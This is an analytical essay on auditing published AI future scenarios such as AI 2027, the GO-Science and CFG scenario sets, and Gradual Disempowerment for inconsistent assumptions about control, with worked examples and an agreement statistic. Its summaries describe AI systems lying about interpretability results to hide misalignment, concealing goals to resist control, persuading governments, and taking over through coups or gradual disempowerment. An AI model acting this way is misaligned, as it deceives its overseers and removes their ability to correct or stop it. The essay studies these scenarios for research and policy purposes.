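# Auditing long-form AI future scenarios for inconsistent assumptions about control

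## What AI scenarios are and what they assume about control

An AI scenario is a story, with dates, of how artificial intelligence could develop and what could follow, told in enough detail that a reader can check its events against one another. Forecasters, think tanks and government scientists have published several long ones since 2025. Officials use them to test policies against possible futures, and researchers use them to find out where they disagree.

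Every AI scenario contains statements about control. For example, engineers may succeed or fail in switching a system off, or a government may sign a treaty that its inspectors enforce. Some of these statements are explicit and others are implied. If a ministry hands its casework to an AI system and nothing goes wrong, the author has assumed either that the system pursues what the ministry intends or that officials would catch it if it did not. A control premise is any statement in a scenario, explicit or implied, about whether AI systems are directed, corrected or stopped, and by whom. Over many pages, control premises can change or contradict each other without the author or reader noticing. Auditing a scenario for consistency means looking for the places where this happens.

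### Stories, forecasts, sets and plans

A probability forecast assigns a number to a defined event, and later outcomes show how accurate the forecaster's numbers were. A scenario contains hundreds of events, and each added detail makes the whole less probable but easier to examine. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Readers who object that events will surely not unfold exactly as described are therefore right, but they have not yet identified a flaw in the scenario.

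The scenario nearest to a forecast is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence, meaning ability beyond the best humans at virtually any cognitive task. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give "predictive accuracy" as their goal and say they are not recommending anything. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text. In the first ending they completed, the company races ahead. They then started from roughly the same premises and wrote a more hopeful ending, in which it slows down. Each ending is a branch, a continuation that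 shares the scenario's earlier events.

Even here the story differs from the forecast. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for human-level general AI at the time of publication, while their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put more than half of the probability after it, because the smaller probabilities of the later years add up.

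A scenario set presents several futures without favouring any of them. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025), written for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion. Each has two endings and a list of its baseline assumptions, which makes those assumptions easier to check. *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five versions of the year 2030, each followed by an outlook to 2040. GO-Science declined to estimate how likely any of them is. It also left out all UK government policy intervention so that officials can add their own policies and see how they fare.

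A scenario can also be a plan. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, released a second long scenario, which Axios' *First look* (2026) presented as a prescription for slowing everything down. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one plausible enough to aim for, and "the least bad plan we currently know of".

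A premise about control makes a different claim depending on the kind of text it appears in. *AI 2027* is a forecast, so when its characters leave a dangerous system running, Kokotajlo and colleagues are claiming that people in that position probably would. *AI 2040* is a plan, so when its governments sign and keep a treaty, the claim is that they should and could. GO-Science presents a set of scenarios and claims only that each combination of circumstances is coherent and worth preparing for. Evidence that governments seldom keep such treaties would count heavily against a forecast, less against a plan, and hardly at all against one scenario in a set. Contradictory premises, however, are a serious flaw in all three, because events that cannot occur together cannot serve as a prediction or a goal.

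### Five questions in one word

"Control" runs together at least five questions that a scenario can answer separately.

- Is the system aligned? An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or overseers intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else.
- Can people correct or stop it? A system is controlled if people can restrict it, correct it or shut it down, whether or not it is aligned.
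- Do people know whether it is aligned? Verified alignment means that people have good grounds for believing a system to be aligned, which is a different matter from its being so.
- Whose instructions does it follow? The answer may be a user, a company, a government or a handful of people inside one.
- Do human decisions still shape what happens? People may keep every formal power over their machines and find that the economy, or the course of a war, no longer turns on what they decide.

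The answers are partly connected. An aligned system will accept correction if its overseers intend it to, so alignment normally brings some control. A misaligned system may follow instructions for months because doing so serves its own ends, in which case the answer about instructions holds only temporarily. A system can also be misaligned even though its overseers had good grounds to trust it, for example because it passed every test its engineers knew. Inferring one answer from another therefore requires a further premise, which authors tend to leave out.

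In an early passage of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues distinguish between whether a model is aligned and whether anyone knows that it is. OpenBrain assures the government that its model Agent-1 has been "aligned" and will refuse malicious requests. The company's own alignment team is less sure, and wonders whether the model has a robust commitment to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things the evaluation process can check. The team can't settle the question because the techniques for reading the model's internal workings are not yet good enough. At this point in the story, Agent-1 may or may not be aligned, no one has verified that it is, and the company can still retrain or withdraw it. A reader who took the company's assurance as fact would later see a contradiction that isn't in the text.

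GO-Science instead combines several of these questions into a single scale. One of the six uncertainties behind its scenarios is "Security", scored from 1 to 5. At the bottom, AI systems often act in unintended ways, evade human control and reason in ways that nobody can fully explain, while malicious use is severe and widespread. At the top, systems do as intended, stay within human control and reason in ways that people can follow. This simplification is defensible for a briefing tool because these properties often occur together. However, the scale has no natural place for a system that does exactly what its makers intend but can no longer be switched off, or for one that works against its makers but remains securely contained. GO-Science does not discuss such combinations when it introduces the scale, so readers will see them only if they consider each property separately.

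The word "control" can mislead because its meaning can change within a few lines. In summarising Take-Off, the scenario with the most capable AI, the Government Office for Science uses it in three consecutive sentences. They say that the United States controls access to the leading systems, that the systems have concealed goals to resist control, and that the systems now have significant control over critical systems. These statements are consistent because the first concerns who may use the technology, the second whether people can direct or stop it, and the third what it runs. Recording all three under one heading would make them look contradictory, since control would appear to be held by the United States, contested and lost.

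### A misaligned system that people can still stop

By the time *AI 2027* splits into its two endings, OpenBrain's models are systematically plotting to gain power over humans. Researchers have caught the leading model lying about the results of interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, apparently because the finished research could have exposed its misalignment. The news has leaked. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, the company must now choose between continuing at full speed and going back to a less capable model. The evidence is "speculative but frightening", China is a few months behind, and the officials and executives who decide could lose a great deal of power if they slow down.

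*AI 2027* can consistently describe a model that has turned against its makers and a meeting in which those makers weigh their options, because what the model wants is separate from what it can currently do. The model is misaligned but still controlled for as long as the company can shelve it. The partial discovery of its misalignment is consistent too, since the people in the meeting have grounds for suspicion but no proof, and can choose whether to act. Human decisions matter as much at this point as anywhere in the scenario, because the whole future depends on one of them.

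In the racing branch, the assumption about alignment stays the same, but the assumption about whether people can stop the system changes. The government deploys the AI throughout the military and among policymakers, and the AI uses its skill at planning and persuasion to ease this deployment. The AI Futures Project describes the government as so captured by the end that it is very unlikely to shut the system down. The text therefore includes a cause for the change. A critic can fairly dispute whether that cause is strong enough, but this would be a disagreement about how governments behave and would not show that the scenario contradicts itself.

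One scenario may also need different answers for different systems at the same date. In the branch where OpenBrain slows down, the American superintelligence is aligned with its overseers while the Chinese one, less capable but also superintelligent, is misaligned, and the two sides strike a bargain. An audit therefore has to record which AI is aligned, and when. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues against treating alignment as the goal at all. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer and the way it would lower the barriers to dangerous technologies, and that getting individual systems to refuse harmful requests does not remove this danger once many groups can build systems to their own taste. Militaries, open-source groups and people who prize unrestricted inquiry would draw the line between safe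 and dangerous knowledge in different places. On this argument, a scenario could contain many aligned systems and still end badly because of one that another group built.

### Aligned systems and the loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors (2025) describe a path to catastrophe that doesn't require machines to rebel. They argue that economies, cultures and states currently serve people tolerably well for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, these systems depend on people, since firms need workers, wages pay for what firms sell, and governments rely on taxes. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and payments to labour have stayed near 60% for more than a century.

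If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people, and people lose much of their ability to steer them deliberately. Money no longer flows mainly to workers, so households lose their influence as consumers. Workers whose labor nobody needs gain no leverage by striking. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens have a say. Firms that insist on close human oversight become slower than their rivals and lose to them, so managers willing to reduce oversight replace those who would resist. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder version, in which people may grow richer while their share of the decisions shrinks, from a harsher one in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. In the milder version, economic growth would be strong, which is partly why people might not notice their loss of control.

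The obvious remedies can make things worse. If the government taxes the AI economy and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state while the state depends less on them. The task of keeping the economy in line with human interests then falls to the state, which is under the same pressures. All of this can happen even if every AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals", so Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough.

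They use "alignment" for the degree to which any system, including a market or a state, satisfies what humans want. In that sense, an economy can become misaligned while every AI system in it is aligned in the narrower sense defined above. "Loss of control" can also have a broad meaning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies "gradual loss of control" as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. A scenario's author who writes in one chapter that the systems are aligned and in another that humanity has lost control may mean that control was lost gradually while each system remained aligned in the narrower sense. An auditor has to find out whether this is what the author means before objecting.

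Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not manage to coordinate against their loss of power, because pressure in one domain spills into the next. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, will use their growing wealth to influence both policy and opinion. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes the danger worse and none that checks it. In his view, they show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Based on history, he would expect movements, countermovements and open conflict, possibly set off by the mere expectation of powerful AI. This objection is somewhat overstated, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider taxes, oversight laws and cultural resistance, and explain why they expect most of these to be stopgaps. But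 their explanation rests on general incentives, and Jedlička is right that we cannot tell from incentives alone how a threatened population will act. The two sides disagree about how plausible the scenarios are, but neither finds the idea of obedient machines and powerless people incoherent.

Published scenarios contain a similar mixture. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy, the systems are "generally safe" and Security is among the highest scores, yet economic incentives push humans "out of the loop" for most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad. GO-Science presents this as a problem of jobs and national dependence. In light of Kulveit and colleagues' work, it is also an early stage of disempowerment, although GO-Science does not say so.

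Whether human decisions still shape what happens is also a question for the hopeful plan, *AI 2040*. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that only 8% of Americans in the scenario are in paid work by the mid-2030s, while the economy roughly doubles every year. The plan is also meant to spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible, and those premises must give people the influence that wages and taxes give them now. Late in the story, the humans may choose to step back. One of the plan's authors, answering comments on *AI 2040*, wrote that in practice people "should mostly be handing off to the AIs" by the time of the epilogue, and conceded that it may be very hard to make AI systems competent enough at philosophy to deserve it. After a voluntary handover, human decisions still shape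 what happens if the single decision to hand over is enough. If people must also be able to reverse that decision, the answer depends on whether they still can. Scenario writers have to state which of the two they mean.

### Aligned to whom

The definition of alignment does not require the overseers to be numerous, lawful or kind. *AI-enabled coups*, published in 2025 by researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the possibility that a small group could use AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, administer and keep quiet, and those people could refuse. The AI Futures Project lists the same danger among the lessons of *AI 2027*: rulers served by fully loyal superintelligent systems could hold on to power without having to heed the law, the public or even their former allies. Scenarios of this kind depend on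 alignment succeeding. The list has a separate entry for AI systems that develop their own goals, which would require alignment to fail.

A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that if someone told AI systems to take over a country, and the systems did so and then handed that person power, the result would be encouraging evidence about alignment. But the commenter also thought that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they cannot easily use other people to monitor it during the attempt. A scenario in which a coup succeeds and the usurpers stay in charge therefore rests on a strong assumption about alignment, even if its author never mentions the subject. If the author said earlier that nobody knew how to align such systems, the scenario should explain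 what changed.

The slower ending of *AI 2027* is a coup story with a mild outcome. The superintelligence is aligned with an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials, and gives them excellent advice on furthering their own goals. The committee controls the superintelligence and almost everyone else has no say, but it uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. The prosperity that follows therefore depends on the assumption that the committee's members have good character, which technical success could not ensure.

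Companies can also be the ones who control AI. The Big AI scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* assumes capable AI agents that still need human oversight. In one of its two endings, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. An entry that reads "humans remain in control" would be true of this world, but it would omit the most important fact, which is that the systems obey the firms and not governments.

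### AI as normal technology

A different school doubts that a model's goals deserve so much attention. In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of more than 15,000 words. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to spread through society as those did, gradually, as firms, laws, habits and infrastructure change. They reject "fast takeoff", a sudden leap in capability, and describe their essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition.

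*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, argues that the benefits and dangers of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Hospitals, regulators, insurers and courts can therefore intervene after a model is finished but before it harms a patient or crashes a market. On this view, people can mostly correct or stop a system, and their ability to do so depends mostly on institutions. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, summarizes the attitude as control "through normal order", without treating the situation as unprecedented.

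This view has considerable merit. It fits how earlier technologies became tolerably safe, and it explains why a misaligned system need not cause a catastrophe, because a program with bad goals can do little harm if it has access to little. It is also a useful corrective to scenarios in which a laboratory result changes the whole world within a few pages without any regulator, customer or court getting in the way.

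Critics dispute the argument that slow change will keep AI safe. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six theses, including that advanced AI will be slow to spread, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is sufficient to mitigate the risk. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the impacts may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies or that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be right, for reasons that have more to do with AI not being normal.

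Much of the disagreement is about where the decisive events take place. In *AI 2027* they take place inside one company. The public is months behind what the company has, and once AI systems are doing the research, those months amount to a huge gap in capability, so a small group makes the important decisions with little oversight. In that case, courts and insurers would act too late. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a system that does a company's research is already deployed within the company, and that a regulator can reach it there. The argument would then be about whether regulators in fact can, which depends more on law and access than on the model. The AI Futures Project says the goals of superintelligent systems will determine the future, while Narayanan and Kapoor give that role to the institutions around the systems. Each position is consistent, and a scenario can rest on either,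 but an author who uses the first to explain why nobody could stop a system in March and the second to explain why a regulator stopped a similar one in June needs to justify the switch.

A scenario written from the normal-technology view could leave out whether its AI systems are aligned and still be complete by its own standards, because it would rely on oversight and slow adoption to keep them under control. Readers who hold the opposing view would see a serious omission. Narayanan and Kapoor remark in the guide that contradictory worldviews can "each seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". People seldom write down what seems tautological to them, so many assumptions about control never appear in a scenario's text.

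## Contradictions, unexplained changes and unlikely events

A test for inconsistency has to cover a scenario's unstated assumptions as well as its text, because unstated assumptions can also contradict each other. For this test, a scenario consists of dated statements, such as "in March 2028 the company can still retrain the model", and background rules, which are the general causal claims the scenario relies on, such as "a robust treaty needs a way to verify compliance". A scenario is inconsistent if no possible course of events would make all the statements and rules true together.

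*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) defines plot holes in short stories in almost the same way. A statement is a continuity error if the rest of the story implies that it is false. The definition also allows for the reader's own beliefs about the world when working out what the story implies, because stories leave most common knowledge unstated.

The definition does not settle which statement is wrong. If three statements cannot all be true but any two of them can, each pair implies that the third is false. All three therefore count as errors, and changing any one of them would remove the problem. The philosopher David Lewis discussed a famous example, Dr Watson's old war wound, which Arthur Conan Doyle put in two different places. Lewis suggested working out what is true in such a story from revised versions that stay close to the original. This is a good approach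 to scenarios too, since the size of the smallest adequate revision shows how serious the fault is. An author can correct a wrong month by changing one word, but correcting a wrong assumption about who can stop an AI system may require a different ending.

Dates matter because a premise can be true in one month and false in the next. The statements "In May nobody can switch the model off" and "In June regulators switch it off" are consistent on their own. They conflict only if we assume that things stay the same until something changes them. Readers assume this automatically, and without it an author would have to repeat in every chapter that the company still exists. If the text gives a cause for the change, the change is explained and is not a fault.

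Leaving out a single event can create a contradiction. In one fairy tale that Sclar and colleagues used, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep and he chases a prince. A language model's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while still asleep. People who know a long AI scenario only from a summary may find contradictions that are not in the full text.

### Four faults in one short story

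Here is an invented scenario, short enough to audit by eye.

- **Preface:** This scenario assumes that governments pass no new laws on AI.
- **March:** No test can establish whether a model is aligned.
- **May:** The laboratory confirms that its successor model is aligned. Copies of the successor run in data centres in twelve countries, so nobody will ever be able to switch it off.
- **June:** Regulators switch the successor off.

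The last two sentences contradict each other outright. They cannot both be true at the same date, because "ever" includes June. In formal logic, adding a statement to a contradictory set never makes it consistent, because the original statements remain. In ordinary prose, however, an extra sentence can help by narrowing what an earlier one meant. For example, the author could add, "By 'nobody', the laboratory's engineers meant nobody at the laboratory."

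This repair reveals another fault, a rule that applies to one actor but not to another. The engineers cannot switch the successor off because its copies are in twelve countries, yet the regulators can, and the story doesn't explain why. One more sentence would explain it: "On the same morning, regulators in all twelve countries cut the power to the data centres on their own territory."

In longer scenarios this fault often concerns incentives. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a blog post about testing policy proposals by writing them as stories, warns of plans in which a relevant actor "doesn't follow their incentives" for no apparent reason. For example, two countries may race towards advanced AI because each fears the other, then sign an agreement that neither looks for a way out of. The post recommends asking whether the story's world is in equilibrium, meaning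 that every actor is already doing what serves it best, given what the others are doing.

The laboratory could not verify alignment in March but can in May, and the story mentions no new method, so the change is unexplained. The author could add, "In April, researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings," or, "The laboratory was mistaken, because it had only rerun the old tests and the successor had learned to pass them." Either sentence would fix the problem, but the first means that the regulators shut down a safe system in June, and the second means that they shut down a dangerous one. An auditor can point out the gap but shouldn't fill it for the author.

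The remaining fault is a conflict between the author's stated assumptions and those the story depends on. The preface rules out new laws, yet the regulators need legal power to shut down a private company's product. The author could add, "Each regulator used an existing law that lets it disconnect any equipment endangering the electricity grid." Such conflicts are easy to miss because only one of the conflicting assumptions is written down. To find the other, an auditor has to work out what must be true for an event to happen and compare that with the stated assumptions. The AI Futures Project caught this kind of problem in one of its own drafts, where a treaty depended on verification technology that did not yet exist.

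Research on fiction has produced similar categories. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the inconsistencies in stories written by language models into 19 types, including "causeless effects", abilities that come and go without explanation, and breaches of the story world's own rules. The researchers also used a model to plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories, and two professional novelists who were asked to find them found fewer than a fifth. The novelists finished all 200 stories within two days and would probably have found more if they had read more slowly. But unlike most readers of an AI scenario, they had studied the list of error types beforehand and knew they were looking for mistakes.

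### What only looks like a fault

Two claims in a scenario can conflict because a character is wrong. If the laboratory believes in May that its model is aligned and the narrator reveals in July that it never was, the scenario does not contradict itself, because the first claim is about the laboratory's belief and the second is about the model. Scenarios about misaligned AI contain many such pairs because they are often about deception. Sclar and colleagues found that language models searching for plot holes often misread characters' motives, for instance by treating a bluff as a continuity error. They also tested a simple program that compared sentences two at a time, without the context. It scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for recognising whether a story had an error and locating it. Undergraduates studying English scored 0.68, and always answering "no error" would have scored 0.50.

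An author could excuse any contradiction after the event by saying that a character was mistaken. This defence should count only if the text attributes the mistaken claim to somebody or gives the reader some reason to doubt it.

Branches of a scenario may also contradict each other, because they never happen in the same world. For example, a company can keep its model running in one ending and shelve it in the other. But both endings have to fit the events before the split. If the shared part of the story establishes that no government could have stopped the project, a branch in which a government stops it contradicts the shared part.

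An author may also leave a question open. A scenario might never settle whether a foreign laboratory stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and all scenarios leave most points unsettled. This becomes a problem when later events depend on the answer. If the foreign laboratory catches up in August because it has the weights, and fails in October because it never had them, the scenario contradicts itself, even though it never directly says whether the theft happened.

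Finally, an event may be unlikely but consistent with the rest of the story, as when regulators in twelve countries act on the same morning.

### Consistency and probability

A consistent outcome can be very unlikely. For example, a fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row. Statements that are each very likely to be true can also be inconsistent when taken together. In a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 90% chance of losing, but they cannot all lose because one must win.

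If ten premises each have a 90% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. If they are not independent, that chance can be as high as 90%, when the premises are either all true or all false, or as low as zero, as in the lottery. Premises about control are seldom independent. For example, a company that can verify whether its models are aligned is probably also better at correcting them. Multiplying the premises' probabilities is therefore a poor way to estimate how likely a whole scenario is. An inconsistent scenario has a probability of zero, but a consistent one could still have almost any probability. Kosow (2015), a futures researcher at the University of Stuttgart, treats consistency as a necessary but not a sufficient condition for plausibility.

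Added detail tends to make a story feel more likely, so people's intuitions are unreliable here. Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, and judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

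Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a description of a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank what the police might conclude. Some students ranked the possibility that he "killed one of his employees", and others ranked the possibility that he "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police". The second group ranked its version as more likely, even though he could have killed an employee for other reasons. The error is much rarer when people estimate how many cases out of a hundred fit a description, and some psychologists attribute part of it to the ambiguity of the word "probable". That ambiguity cannot explain all of it, because Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when people chose between bets on rolls of a die, where the word did not appear.

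Many repairs add a cause, and these findings suggest that a repaired scenario may seem more likely than the draft when it is in fact less likely. In the invented scenario, the April discovery makes the May confirmation easier to believe. But the laboratory could have gained the ability to verify alignment in some other way, so the version with the April discovery is less probable than one that leaves the cause open.

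An earlier report by the same two psychologists, *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981), suggests why this happens. They proposed that people often judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can reach it in a mental simulation. They studied this with a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car at a junction. In one version he had taken an unusual route home at the normal time, and in the other he had left work early and driven his usual route. Students completed the sentence "If only...". In the first version, 33 first answers changed the route and 2 changed the departure time. In the second, 8 changed the route and 16 the time. Nobody in either group wrote that he might have reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, which would also have saved him.

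Kahneman and Tversky concluded that when people alter a story, they prefer to remove something surprising (a "downhill" change) and rarely add something surprising (an "uphill" change). A scenario therefore convinces readers when it runs downhill from the present to its ending. From informal observation, they thought that a scenario's plausibility depended much more on its least plausible step than on the number of steps. If so, readers barely notice that a story becomes less probable as it gets longer. This error is worst for plans, which can be almost certain to fail somewhere even when each step is likely to succeed.

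They also expected people to favour stories whose turning points are dramatic events, and to underestimate incremental change. They offered this as a hypothesis, without evidence. If they are right, readers will think a sudden seizure of power by an AI system is more likely than the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, whichever is actually more likely.

Writing more than one scenario may help keep people from overestimating the likelihood of any one of them. Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood*, found that how likely a causal story seems depends partly on whether people have thought of one such story or several. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing a scenario in painstaking detail can lead writers to overestimate its likelihood, and says it writes many scenarios partly to avoid fixating on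 one.

Another remedy would be to attach probabilities to scenarios, but planners have disagreed about this for decades. Herman Kahn, who introduced scenarios into military planning at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and Pierre Wack, who made them famous at Shell in the 1970s, both refused to do it. They wanted generals and executives to consider what was possible, and Wack thought numbers would make the stories look like forecasts. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) draws on more than 100 scenario projects to argue for using them. Millett observed that teams drift towards the scenarios they find most interesting, and that having to give a number makes people explain their judgments and reveal unstated assumptions. The second observation is a good reason for an auditor to ask for probabilities, although the auditor doesn't need them to establish that two premises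 contradict each other.

### Does consistency rule out surprise?

Real history often looks incoherent in advance. Hitler and Stalin divided Poland in September 1939, after spending most of the 1930s denouncing each other's systems. If a scenario written in 1938 had included this, a careful reviewer might have thought it was a mistake. One objection to auditing is therefore that if auditors remove everything that doesn't fit, they will remove exactly the events that scenarios are supposed to prepare people for.

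Scenario researchers have made this objection too. In *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?* (2005), Postma and Liebl proposed deliberately "inconsistent scenarios", arguing that insisting on causality and consistency limits what planners can imagine. Trends can be paradoxical, with a development and its opposite growing at the same time. Kosow reports a related criticism from research on social and technical transitions, that inconsistencies are signs of dynamics and change. Kosow adds that authors may have very good reasons to keep some of them.

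Much of this is right, but it applies to a stricter idea of consistency than the one defined above. Kosow points out that whether two elements of a scenario are consistent depends on the criterion used, and criteria differ. Some methods require the parts of a scenario to support one another. A country where machines do most of the work while the tax system still depends on wages might fail that test, because the two arrangements are in tension. Yet such a country could easily exist for several years, and the tension would be one of the most important facts about it. It passes under the definition used here because both statements can be true at once.

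This kind of audit requires scenarios to explain surprising events, not to avoid them. The 1938 scenario could have included a one-sentence explanation that Hitler wanted to avoid a war on two fronts and Stalin wanted territory and time. The event would still be surprising, but readers could judge whether the explanation was good enough.

Some actors act without good reasons. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that the equilibrium test "really goes out the window with people like Trump", and pointed to tariffs and export controls that seemed to follow whim instead of any national interest. The AI Futures Project partly anticipates this objection in a footnote, accepting that actors may behave against their interests through ignorance or failures of coordination, and asking only that the author make the reasons explicit. Impulsiveness can be one of those reasons, but the author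 then has to account for it in the rest of the scenario. If a president scraps export controls on a whim in chapter two, the author needs to explain why the same president patiently keeps an unpopular treaty in chapter six.

The objection still has some force because auditors have to rely on background rules, and some of those rules are only habits of thought. In 1938, a year before the Nazi-Soviet pact, "ideological enemies do not make pacts" would have looked like a safe rule. An auditor should therefore write down the rule behind each alleged fault, so that the author can reject the rule and keep the event. Some events will also have causes that nobody can supply, since historians still argue about the causes of some that happened long ago. The author can mark such an event as an unexplained shock that the scenario assumes, so that readers know the rest of the story depends on it.

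## Assumption tables

An assumption table lists a scenario's premises. Each row gives a premise, its date, the passage it rests on, and whether the text states or only implies it. Two contradictory premises may be forty pages apart, and one of them may only be implied. The table puts them next to each other, and the auditor has to spell out the implied premises to fill it in.

### Building the table

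The auditor starts by splitting the text into dated claims, one per row. A short passage often contains several. In Take-off (not GO-Science's Take-Off), the fastest-moving of the five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, AI systems run entire organisations by 2030, while the people in leadership posts approve what the systems recommend. That description contains at least three claims: the systems do the managing, people still hold the posts, and people rarely refuse. If a board removed its AI managers in 2031, only the third claim would be in doubt. Where the text gives no date, the auditor records the earliest and latest dates that fit.

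Next, the auditor marks the claims that bear on control. A claim bears on control if changing it could change the answer to any of the five questions set out earlier, from whether the system is aligned to whether human decisions still shape what happens. At this stage it is better to mark too many claims than too few. Even a sentence about tax revenue can be relevant, since Kulveit and colleagues argue that states heed their citizens partly because they tax them.

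For each marked claim, the auditor records:

- the passage, word for word
- the AI system it concerns, and whether the narrator or a character makes the claim
- which of the five questions it answers
- whether the text states it or implies it
- what would have to be true for it to hold

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because the answer may be a condition that people in the field rarely mention. For example, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares an ordinary agent with a superintelligent one in two simulated worlds that differ only in how many leads are useless. In the easy world, even random choices soon succeed, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.8 times as fast. When 75% of the leads are noise, it is 7.5 times as fast, mostly because the ordinary agent slows down. The superintelligent agent's own time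 barely changes, from 12 steps to 13. A story in which superintelligence remakes the world within months therefore depends on two conditions, which the table lists separately: the work is hard enough for intelligence to matter a great deal, and a superintelligent system can finish it quickly.

Finally, the auditor groups the rows by system and question, sorts each group by date, and reads down each column. Wherever an answer changes, the scenario should give a cause dated between the old answer and the new one. In the previous section's invented scenario, the entries on verification would read "impossible" in March and "done" in May, with no cause in between. The auditor also compares the column of conditions with the author's assumptions in the preface. In the same scenario, the auditor would find that the regulators' need for legal powers conflicts with the promise of no new laws.

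### Measuring agreement between two readers

Two people should code the text, because one person's table contains only what that person noticed. They first agree on the list of claims so that they judge the same things, and then each fills in the columns without seeing the other's answers. They can measure their agreement on any column with fixed categories.

The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure, because two people who guessed would often match as well. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

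κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders sort 100 claims by whether they bear on control.

| | Second coder: control | Second coder: not control | Total |
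|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: control | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: not control | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 of the 100 claims, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would choose "control" with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and both would choose "not control" with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so pₑ is 0.60. Kappa is then 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63, well below the raw agreement of 0.85.

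Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category is rare. If each coder marked only 10 claims out of 100 and 5 of those were the same, they would agree on 90 claims, but kappa would be only 0.44. The coders should therefore publish the whole grid along with kappa. They should also go through the disputed claims one by one, because disputes often expose ambiguities in the scenario. Kappa does not apply to the conditions column, where the entries are free text, so the coders have to compare those entries directly.

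High agreement between coders doesn't show that they are right. Two coders who both expect AI to spread slowly will leave out the same premises because both take them for granted. Pairing coders who disagree about AI would be sensible.

### Seven takeover stories side by side

The best precedent is from 2021, when the researchers Clarke and Martin compared seven published stories of AI takeover. They defined a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems whose goals are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?*, a short summary of their work, mentions a survey aimed at leading researchers in AI safety and governance. Respondents thought that three of the seven stories covered half of all existential catastrophes from AI.

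Clarke and Martin found that three variables were enough to tell the stories apart: whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what kind of misalignment causes the takeover. They distinguished "outer" misalignment, where a system pursues the badly chosen goal it was trained on, from "inner" misalignment, where it picks up a different goal during training.

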